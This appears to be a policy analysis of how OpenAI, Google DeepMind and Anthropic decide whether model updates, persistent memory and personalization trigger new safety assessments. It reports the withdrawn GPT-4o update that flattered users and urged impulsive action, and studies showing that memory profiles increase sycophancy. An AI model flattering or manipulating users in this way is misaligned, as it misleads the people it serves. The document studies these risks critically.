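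Anthropic used a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5, which it released on 24 July 2026 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes gains in coding, computer use, long office tasks, mathematics and science. But the company judged Opus 5 "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, and found no new worrying signs of misalignment. Under version 3.4 of the policy, that judgment meant Anthropic didn't have to publish a separate risk analysis, however much Opus 5 had improved on Opus 4.8.

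Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4.1, Anthropic still ran evaluations under its policy and published a system card. It had done the same for Opus 4.8, concluding that the model didn't go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and stronger model. Anthropic also reported that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests, a gain that an overall comparison with Mythos Preview would have hidden.

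### Three Gemini Flash updates in six weeks

Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 21 July and 2 September 2026. Flash models are the cheaper, faster Gemini models. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework applied to all three, but the company fully assessed only 3.7 Flash.

For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind relied on its February assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached no Critical Capability Level. The model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), describes 3.1 Pro as the company's most generally capable model and reports that 3.6 Flash showed no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the framework's risk domains. The company ran additional tests only for cyberattacks, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold there, and found 3.6 Flash still below the critical level.

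The benchmarks in the same card make this conclusion harder to accept. The new model beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark listed, scoring 49% against 12% on long software engineering tasks. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, it scored 63.9% against 42.6%. AI research is one of the framework's domains, so the 21-point gain looks relevant. Google DeepMind may have seen no such gain on its own tests for that domain, but the card doesn't include those scores.

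The February assessment also predates the Tracked Capability Levels, which the company introduced in April. The 3.6 Flash card mentions only critical levels, so readers can't tell whether anyone checked the model against the tracked levels.

Three weeks later, Google DeepMind gave 3.7 Flash a full assessment and a separate report. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model reached no tracked or critical level, but it reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and CBRN threats. Some expert testers obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both CBRN scenarios. The company still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the model gave some details only when experts steered it.

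In February, 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold, so a later model crossed it. That may well have been 3.7 Flash, which scored 82.1% on a biology benchmark against 76.1% for 3.6 Flash. But it could have been 3.6 Flash, for which Google DeepMind reported no new CBRN tests. If 3.6 Flash was already over the threshold, customers used it for about three weeks without the risk analysis that an alert should bring, though Google DeepMind had strengthened the model's CBRN and cyber safeguards.

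Google DeepMind doesn't explain in the card why 3.7 Flash needed a full assessment when 3.6 hadn't. Its score on the long software tasks had risen from 48.6% to 65.3%, but 3.6 Flash had been even further ahead of 3.1 Pro. Timing may be a better explanation, because Google DeepMind was testing at fixed intervals at that point and had assessed 3.1 Pro about six months earlier.

Google DeepMind reused the three-week-old results from 3.7 for 3.8 Flash because, according to its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), there was no material increase in the relevant domains. At the launch, Google advertised "substantial gains" in software engineering and agentic tasks, according to tbreak (2026). Both statements can be true, because a model can get better at ordinary programming without getting better at breaking into computers.

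This was a better use of old results than the one in July, because Google DeepMind compared 3.8 Flash with a recent, fully assessed model, as the framework requires. However, that model, 3.7 Flash, had already reached two alert thresholds, so a fairly small gain could have mattered. Google DeepMind had run extra cyber tests on 3.6 Flash for that reason but reported none for 3.8 Flash. On the same day, it released a cybersecurity variant, 3.8 Flash Cyber, only to trusted testers and governments, as described in The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026).

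### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Version 2.0 of its framework was then seven weeks old, but the resulting dispute was mainly about whether Google had kept promises it made outside the framework to publish its results.

In 2023 Google promised the White House a safety report for every major release more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly met that description, since Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google also promised to be open about its risk assessments and explain any part outsiders played in them.

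On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini said the company hadn't published a card because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Anyone could use the model for free.

Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release, and one governance expert called it "meager". Google had said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version, and a longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter organised by PauseAI that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable.

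According to Nolan, Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others. But Google has said that it gave the institute the model only after the public release. The company may have tested the model properly itself, but the label "experimental" is a poor reason to delay publication, because a model can cause the same harm whatever its label.

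A similar argument arose in February 2026, when Google released an upgrade to Gemini's Deep Think mode without safety results. The critic Nathan Calvin called the omission "nuts" given the jump in capabilities. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google first made a statement that it had to correct, then argued that the upgrade's greater capability didn't trigger the framework's requirements. Later that month the company published a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro that focused on Deep Think mode, which answered much of the criticism for the newer model.

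### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, then nine days old, probably didn't require OpenAI to assess the update. Nobody has suggested that the updated model was close to a threshold for biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. The framework doesn't track sycophancy, and OpenAI had just moved persuasion out of it.

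The update went through OpenAI's ordinary release process, which the company described a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

1. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good.
2. Safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
3. In A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it.
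4. Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, mainly in tone and style.

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their tests weren't yet part of the release process. OpenAI also checks potential frontier models for severe risks before release, though its account doesn't make clear whether this update counted as one.

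OpenAI launched the update because its test results were favourable, despite the testers' unease. The software developer Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong decision. It could have delayed the launch for a few days to investigate what was bothering the testers, although a vague unease would have been weak grounds for cancelling the update.

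A combination of changes probably caused the sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce answers that earn a higher score, and OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that score. People often favor answers that agree with them, so the ratings seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so a framework that lets a company review small changes one at a time could miss harm caused by their combination.

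OpenAI noticed the problem after people began using the updated model. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The response was fast, but it depended on a fault that millions of people could see. Most users would never have noticed an update that made it easier to design a pathogen.

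Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to let some users opt in to an early trial. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it then concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

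These promises concerned how OpenAI releases products, and OpenAI did not change version 2 of its safety framework. It has kept at least part of the promise about announcements. In January 2026, it announced a new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in its *Model Release Notes*. It had changed only the system prompt. Its system card for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol went further.

### Name, gain or commercial importance?

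| Update | Framework version | Compared with | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Published on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | – | Not disclosed at release | No model card |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI beta, then 2 | o3 | Not disclosed | No system card |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | – | Not disclosed | Brief release notes |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Claude Opus 4 | Automated tests | System card addendum |
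| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Additional tests for cyber only | Model card |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Claude Fable 5 | Policy evaluations | System card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI 2 | – | Tests at maximum effort | System card |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | – | Full assessment | Model card and report |
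| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | No additional tests reported | Model card |

The companies gave more weight to whether they had already tested a model at least as strong than to how much an update improved on its predecessor. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were both large improvements on their predecessors, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind exempted them from repeat testing by comparing them to another model. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but comparing general ability can miss a gain in one dangerous skill.

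A model's version number is a poor guide to whether the company fully assessed the model or published a system card for it. Google DeepMind fully assessed 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash but not 3.6 or 3.8 Flash. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, despite its new number, but published one for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that kept its old name. Descriptions such as "experimental" and "not a frontier model" mattered more, because the companies used them to explain why they hadn't published a safety report.

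Commercially important models did not reliably get more scrutiny either. GPT-4o had hundreds of millions of users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's best model. Competition may even have reduced the scrutiny. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first and that safety standards were falling. Her account fits the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google published weeks after the model. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research model had also come weeks late earlier that year. But there is no direct evidence that haste caused either delay.

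The companies have published safety documents more consistently since then. Only one of the four updates from 2025 in the table came with one, whereas all five from 2026 did. These are selected cases, and the Deep Think upgrade of February 2026 is a counterexample, so the trend may be weaker than the table suggests. Public criticism and new legal duties to publish probably both helped, but the companies' documents don't show which mattered more.

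## Would capability gained through persistent memory trigger a new assessment?

Launching a memory feature could lead OpenAI to reassess a product, but none of the three companies has a firm duty to measure how much the stored notes add to a model's capability in the months after launch. This matters if the notes improve the model's performance as well as recording facts about the user, such as a nut allergy. In some experiments since 2025, written lessons raised models' scores on ordinary tasks by 10 to 25 percentage points without any change to the weights. Other experiments found losses or small gains.

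### What stored lessons can add

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model keep a growing playbook of short written lessons. The same model attempts a task, reviews the attempt for lessons, and decides what to add to the playbook. Each entry has a count of how often it helped or misled the model. Simple software merges new entries with old ones and removes duplicates.

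The main test was AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, such as email and file storage, that an agent operates by writing code. The model had no answer key and learned from signals such as whether its code ran. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a playbook, 56.1% when it started with an empty playbook and filled it during the test, and 59.5% when it had also practised beforehand.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also started with an empty store and drew lessons from failures as well as successes. Before each task, software finds the stored lessons from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the model's instructions. Afterwards, a model judges whether the attempt worked. This judge was right 72.7% of the time on one group of shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results, which suggests that an agent can learn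 from feedback that is often wrong.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain, from tests of older models on puzzles and exams. One puzzle was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Early in the test, GPT-4o found that a short program could try every combination, saved the program, and reused it for nearly every later puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but kept doing the arithmetic by hand and hardly improved.

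| Experiment | Model | Task | Without stored lessons | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Everyday apps, all tasks | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Everyday apps, normal tasks only | 54.2% | 65.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Labelling financial documents, no answer key | 70.7% | 67.3% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks on websites | 46.7% | 53.9% |
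| Ouyang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks on websites | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | GPT-4o | Game of 24 | 10% | 99% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Game of 24 | 12% | 14% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2024, a mathematics exam | 23% | 50% |

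A memory store doesn't necessarily improve with use. When Zhang and colleagues tried an older method that lets the model rewrite its whole store after each task, the store shrank in one step from 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no store. The loss on financial documents had a different cause. The model had no answer key or other reliable feedback, so it filled its playbook with misleading lessons.

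Companies already sell this kind of memory. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude keep files between conversations, and Anthropic tells developers that Claude can use them to improve at "recurring workflows". In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that, in an internal test on complex searches, clearing old material out of the context improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. If both figures are relative gains, the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08). The announcement doesn't include the scores or how long the memory had been building up.

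In newer work, AI agents also improve the procedure for building the store. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that this approach reached higher training accuracy than the playbook method with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. In its tests, when a weaker model used what a stronger one had learned, some of the benefit was lost, but less than with earlier methods. This suggests that a store can remain useful after the model that wrote it is replaced.

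### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The software around a model can matter even more than these experiments suggest. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in September 2026 the same GPT-6 Astra weights scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games.

In the lower-scoring Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. It cost about $19,000 to run, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum reasoning in the Standard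 harness.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect two months earlier. It was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which tripled once the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compression (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Companies often decide how much to test an update by comparing it with an older model, and that comparison can be distorted if the two models are tested in different harnesses. Many reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

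This result measures how well a system manages its context during a game, not memory gathered across months of use. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the notes in the Standard harness carry forward throughout one environment, and a new customer's agent would have no such history on its first day anyway. The comparison does show that a test with fixed weights can miss a great deal if the evaluators use the wrong software.

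### From 40% to 65% without a new checkpoint

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January. The model scores 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, a skill relevant to the biological weapons thresholds of all three companies, and the company has set an alert line at 60%. On 1 March the company adds a memory feature for agents. A biotechnology firm then uses an agent every day, and the agent saves lessons about why experiments fail. By 1 July, the same weights with those saved lessons would score 65%.

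If the score rises steadily by 6.25 points a month, the system passes 60% around 7 June. These numbers are hypothetical, but the four-month gain is about as large as one that Zhang and colleagues measured. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion rate on the harder AppWorld tasks rose from 41.5% to 66.0%, though during a test rather than over four months of work.

The biotechnology firm would probably notice the improvement first. Its agent would waste fewer experiments, which is what the firm is paying for, so the firm would have no reason to report anything. The developer's average usage figures would hardly change if most other customers had short or irrelevant notes. The developer might not hold the notes, either. With Anthropic's memory tool, for example, the files stay in storage that the customer controls. Claude processes whatever the agent reads back from them, but that doesn't give Anthropic's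 evaluators the full set of files to test.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI is most likely to detect the capability gain when it launches the memory feature. If it treats the feature as a significant change that makes its existing reports inapplicable, it must run its automated tests before 1 March.

However, if OpenAI's evaluators test the model with an empty memory store, it will still score about 40%, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action. The group could instead request a deeper study in which evaluators fill the store themselves, and an evaluator who expected large gains from memory would have good reason to ask for one.

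After 1 March, OpenAI has no firm duty under the Preparedness Framework to test again, because saved notes don't count as a new or updated deployment. The six-monthly decision under its governance framework could fall around 1 July, just as the system reaches 65%, but OpenAI could make that decision without running a test.

Google DeepMind's framework would not require even the brief check for the launch, since there has been no post-training run. It applies more clearly to the crossing in June, because the company promises to analyse the risk when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google DeepMind can base such a threshold on expert assessments and other information as well as test results, so a model could reach one without a new checkpoint.

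Someone would still have to discover the 65%, and the company is not required to look for the gain. The company would also have to accept that a model with a customer's notes is still the model it promised to assess. There is a good argument that it should, because it wants its tests to cover the systems people will probably build with a model, including agents with a full memory.

**Anthropic.** On the narrow reading of Anthropic's policy, neither the launch nor the later growth requires a separate analysis, because the company hasn't deployed a more capable model. Any analysis of the gain would have to wait for a Risk Report. If Anthropic published its last one on 15 March, the next would be due between 15 June and 15 September. A report published on 15 June might describe the company's models only as of 16 May, three weeks before the system passed the line. The report after that could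 come as late as 15 December.

Anthropic must publish these reports on time, but it doesn't have to test the model with months of stored notes. It promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. Because Anthropic sells memory as a way to improve its agents' work, a serious effort should include agents with full memories. If a report left them out, critics could fairly call it incomplete, but they would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken its policy.

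| Company | Launch on 1 March | Passing 60% in June | Who would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Firm duty to test before launch, if the feature is in scope | No firm duty to retest; possible six-monthly decision | Product staff or the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | No firm duty | Firm duty to analyse the risk, but only once someone establishes that the model has reached the alert threshold | Evaluators or staff who monitor use |
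| Anthropic | No separate analysis on the narrow reading | A Risk Report months later, with tests of full memories left to judgment | Experts who draft the Risk Report |

The developer might well release a newer model before June and test it properly. The firm would still have its notes, and its agent could use them with the new model from the first day. Evaluators might record 45% for the new model with an empty store, while the firm gets 70% with its notes. Comparing the new model with the old one wouldn't reveal this gap either if evaluators had tested both with an empty store. How much the notes still help would depend on the models, since a more capable one may already know much of what they contain.

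### The defence from elicitation and safety buffers

A developer could reply that this case describes poor testing rather than a gap in the rules, because the score at release should already be close to the best anyone can get from the model. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available. Evaluators who do this well would find many of the tricks that a customer's agent later writes down.

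Most of the experiments above compare an agent that has memory with a fairly plain one, so they probably exaggerate what memory would add to a thorough evaluation. GPT-4o scored 19% on the Game of 24 when it had instructions to write code but an empty memory. An evaluator who had supplied the right program would probably have got close to 99% without any memory feature, so memory mostly made up for weak elicitation in that case.

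The AppWorld results support the defence even more strongly. Zhang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.1 build a playbook from practice tasks, then froze it before the test. The model averaged 59.4% if it had an answer key while practising and 57.2% if it didn't, close to the 59.5% it reached with a playbook that kept growing. Building the playbook took 9,517 seconds, or less than three hours. On the financial documents, with an answer key for practice, raising the store's limit from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens didn't improve the score, which went from 78.6% to 78.3%.

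If dangerous tasks work the same way, an afternoon of testing could show evaluators most of the capability an agent would gain over four months. But the practice tasks in AppWorld closely resembled the test tasks. A customer's agent also learns facts that no evaluator could know beforehand, such as how one laboratory's equipment fails or how one company arranges its network. Such memories might remain useful for much longer, at least for work at the same site.

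The second part of the defence is the safety buffer between the alert line and the threshold. If the threshold in the example corresponds to 80%, the firm's system is still 15 points short of it in July. The delay is then undesirable but not dangerous, as long as someone tests the system before it gains those 15 points.

If the model had instead scored 59% at release, it would have triggered no alert, and the same 25-point gain would have taken it to 84%. To prevent a model from crossing the threshold without an alert, the buffer between the alert line and the threshold must be at least as large as the biggest gain that memory could bring before the next assessment, plus any other gains in that period, such as those from training updates that the company judged too small for a full assessment. If such updates added 5 points and memory added 25, a 20-point buffer would be 10 points too small.

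There is no obvious safe size for the buffer. The changes in the table of experiments range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 89, and two models with the same memory system had completely different results on the same puzzle. An average gain is a poor basis for a buffer because an attacker needs only one memory store that works well on one dangerous task. Outsiders can't check whether Google DeepMind allowed for this in its alert thresholds, which are unpublished.

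A developer could also argue that a new assessment changes little if strong safeguards are already in place. Anthropic, for example, plans to maintain its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons whatever a model's exact score. This argument is good for the most capable models but weaker for a cheaper model that has lighter safeguards because it originally scored well below the threshold.

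### Do gains on ordinary tasks carry over to dangerous ones?

The defence depends on what evaluators put in the memory before a test. None of the three companies promises to test with memory that has built up over months, and it is unclear whether any system card reports such a test. Besides whether memory was switched on, readers would need to know how long the agent had worked, what it had worked on, and whether its notes were relevant to the dangerous task.

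Evidence about transfer is also limited, because the 2025 experiments dealt with ordinary work, though some tested skills fairly close to the ones that matter. Suzgun and colleagues report that stored lessons raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 9 points on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. With a playbook, DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on a medical diagnosis test rose from 75.2% to 90.2%. Memory can evidently help with expert knowledge, but these questions had definite answers, whereas making a weapon involves long practical work.

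Lessons from one kind of work may not help much with another. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their agents on websites from unfamiliar domains, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct steps rose from 35.0% to 38.1%, but its share of completed tasks rose only from 1.4% to 1.7%. Similarly, a legitimate firm's notes on growing harmless cells might add little to someone's ability to produce a pathogen. An attacker's notes would be more relevant, but the model's refusals should limit how much it can learn from openly dangerous attempts.

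The quality of feedback probably matters most. A hacking agent finds out within seconds whether an attack on a practice system worked, and a coding agent can see whether its program runs. A laboratory experiment may take weeks, and the agent learns the result only if somebody records it. So a gain like the one in the worked case is more plausible in cyberattacks or AI research than in biology. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a large gain there might not matter under its rules unless it was also relevant to another threshold.

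Developers are better placed to notice capability gained through memory when it affects AI research, because their own staff use agents for that work every day. Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does. If its researchers' agents keep long-term notes, any evidence it gathers from its own progress includes what the notes add. The company has no similar source of evidence for weapons.

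A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Evaluators could have an agent do realistic laboratory or security work for several months, save a copy of its notes at the end of each month, and run the same threshold test with each copy. They would also test the model with an empty memory store and with a playbook they had written in an afternoon. If the model did as well with the playbook as with the final month's notes, developers could reasonably rely on testing before release. If the scores kept rising from month to month, developers would have to test again while customers were using the product, even if the weights had not changed.

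## Would personalization to a single user trigger a new assessment?

Personalization to a single user would probably not trigger a new assessment, because none of the three frameworks clearly requires one when an assistant changes how it treats one person, even if the change harms that person. They mainly address dangerous abilities and severe harm. An assistant that has learned a user's opinions, job and worries may flatter her more without getting better at biology or hacking, so tests of those abilities would give the same scores.

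Personalization poses a different problem from stored lessons, which can raise a model's scores. Personalization changes the model's inclinations, and only toward one user. The model might become sycophantic, agreeing with the user when it should correct her, or become better at changing her mind. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, divides sycophancy into three types: accepting false facts, deferring to the user's values at the expense of objectivity, and confirming "memories" of things the user never told the assistant.

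### How much a user profile adds to sycophancy

The best evidence from real users comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

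Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
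| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had far more effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. If so, a developer could remove much of the effect by rewording the instruction. Some of the increase was also unrelated to the user, since synthetic conversations that had no connection to them raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

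A newer and larger study found a smaller average effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite agreement. It didn't count agreement as a failure when the user was right. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the question.

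When about 32,000 tokens of conversation about science and coding separated the profile from the message, the profile added 3.87 points instead of 6.97. Many memory features add a list of facts to every new conversation, so users may get the most flattering answers to their first questions.

Neither study followed one assistant for months. Two weeks of use is enough to build a profile, but not to show whether an assistant grows more agreeable as the profile gets longer. The results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus also suggest that developers can train a model to resist most of the effect. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their test measures sensitivity, and they don't claim to estimate how often real users encounter the problem.

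### Does personal data make a model more persuasive?

A small experiment and a very large one suggest different conclusions about personalization and persuasion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports the small one, in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. Without them, it had no statistically clear advantage over humans. Because the 64.4% compares GPT-4 with people, it doesn't isolate what the personal details added.

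*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. Personalization added less than one percentage point.

The second result deserves more weight as an estimate of how a few personal details affect persuasion, because its sample was about 85 times as large. But both studies gave the model limited information for a short conversation. An assistant with a year of someone's messages has information about her fears and which arguments have worked on her before, and she may trust it more than she would a stranger. We don't yet know whether that makes it much more persuasive.

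Jain and colleagues offer a hint about how richer context can affect a model's answers. They asked two models to explain political topics with and without a student's past conversations. With those conversations, the explanations moved closer to the student's views by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views accurately. This is closer to flattery than persuasion, since the explanations moved toward the student's views.

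### Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation

Of the three companies' main frameworks, only Google DeepMind's has a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

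The words about interactions fit personalization well because they don't limit the change to one conversation. An evaluator could fairly count influence that builds up over months. But the other conditions exclude most of what the sycophancy studies measured. An assistant that praises a bad business plan leaves the user's belief unchanged or strengthens it. The praise may affect what she does next, but the harm from one failed business is far below severe scale.

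Google DeepMind also places the level under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. A political group that used stored profiles to target voters would fit this definition, but an assistant that drifts into flattery would not, unless "threat actor" is stretched to include the developer.

Manipulation has no Tracked Capability Level either, so a model that manipulated people harmfully but on a modest scale would not reach any level. The company calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially, so a lower tier could be added later.

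One user's growing profile involves no post-training run, so it wouldn't trigger a new assessment even for a model near this level. In a full assessment, evaluators would detect a profile's effect only if they supplied a profile.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a threshold that might have covered extreme cases. The 2023 version of its framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes the definition of the Critical level, which a model would have reached if it could create content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Version 2 removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

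OpenAI's two main reasons were that the risks of persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria, which include harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

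OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed to meet. It was most likely the criterion that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, since false beliefs usually spread slowly and people can sometimes correct them. That criterion would exclude almost any harm from personalization, because an assistant adapts to a user gradually.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports mixed reactions to OpenAI's decision to deal with persuasion through its terms of service. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said the decision "ignores context", because persuasion can be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation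 thought the approach seemed reasonable, because he considered persuasion vaguer than weapons or hacking and hard to evaluate before release.

Radsch's objection matters most for personalization. A study of average effects can find very little even when a few vulnerable people are seriously harmed, and a memory feature gives the assistant details about those people. But the anonymous researcher is right that testing is difficult, and personalization makes it harder because the relevant context doesn't exist before release.

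thezvi accepted that society has to respond to some of these risks but denied that this excuses OpenAI, and he relays a recommendation from OpenAI's own o3 model to reinstate persuasion as at least a Research Category.

A Research Category would have been a sensible compromise, because OpenAI promises to develop threat models for such categories, improve its measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible, without having to define a threshold first. OpenAI still studies persuasion and emotional well-being, but outside the framework.

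OpenAI has since returned to part of the subject because of legal duties. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference among its examples. But OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation, and estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three risks on the list. For manipulation, it prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. After release is the right time to look for effects of personalization, but a team looking for coordinated campaigns would probably overlook one person whose assistant always agrees with her.

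### Could flattery count as misalignment?

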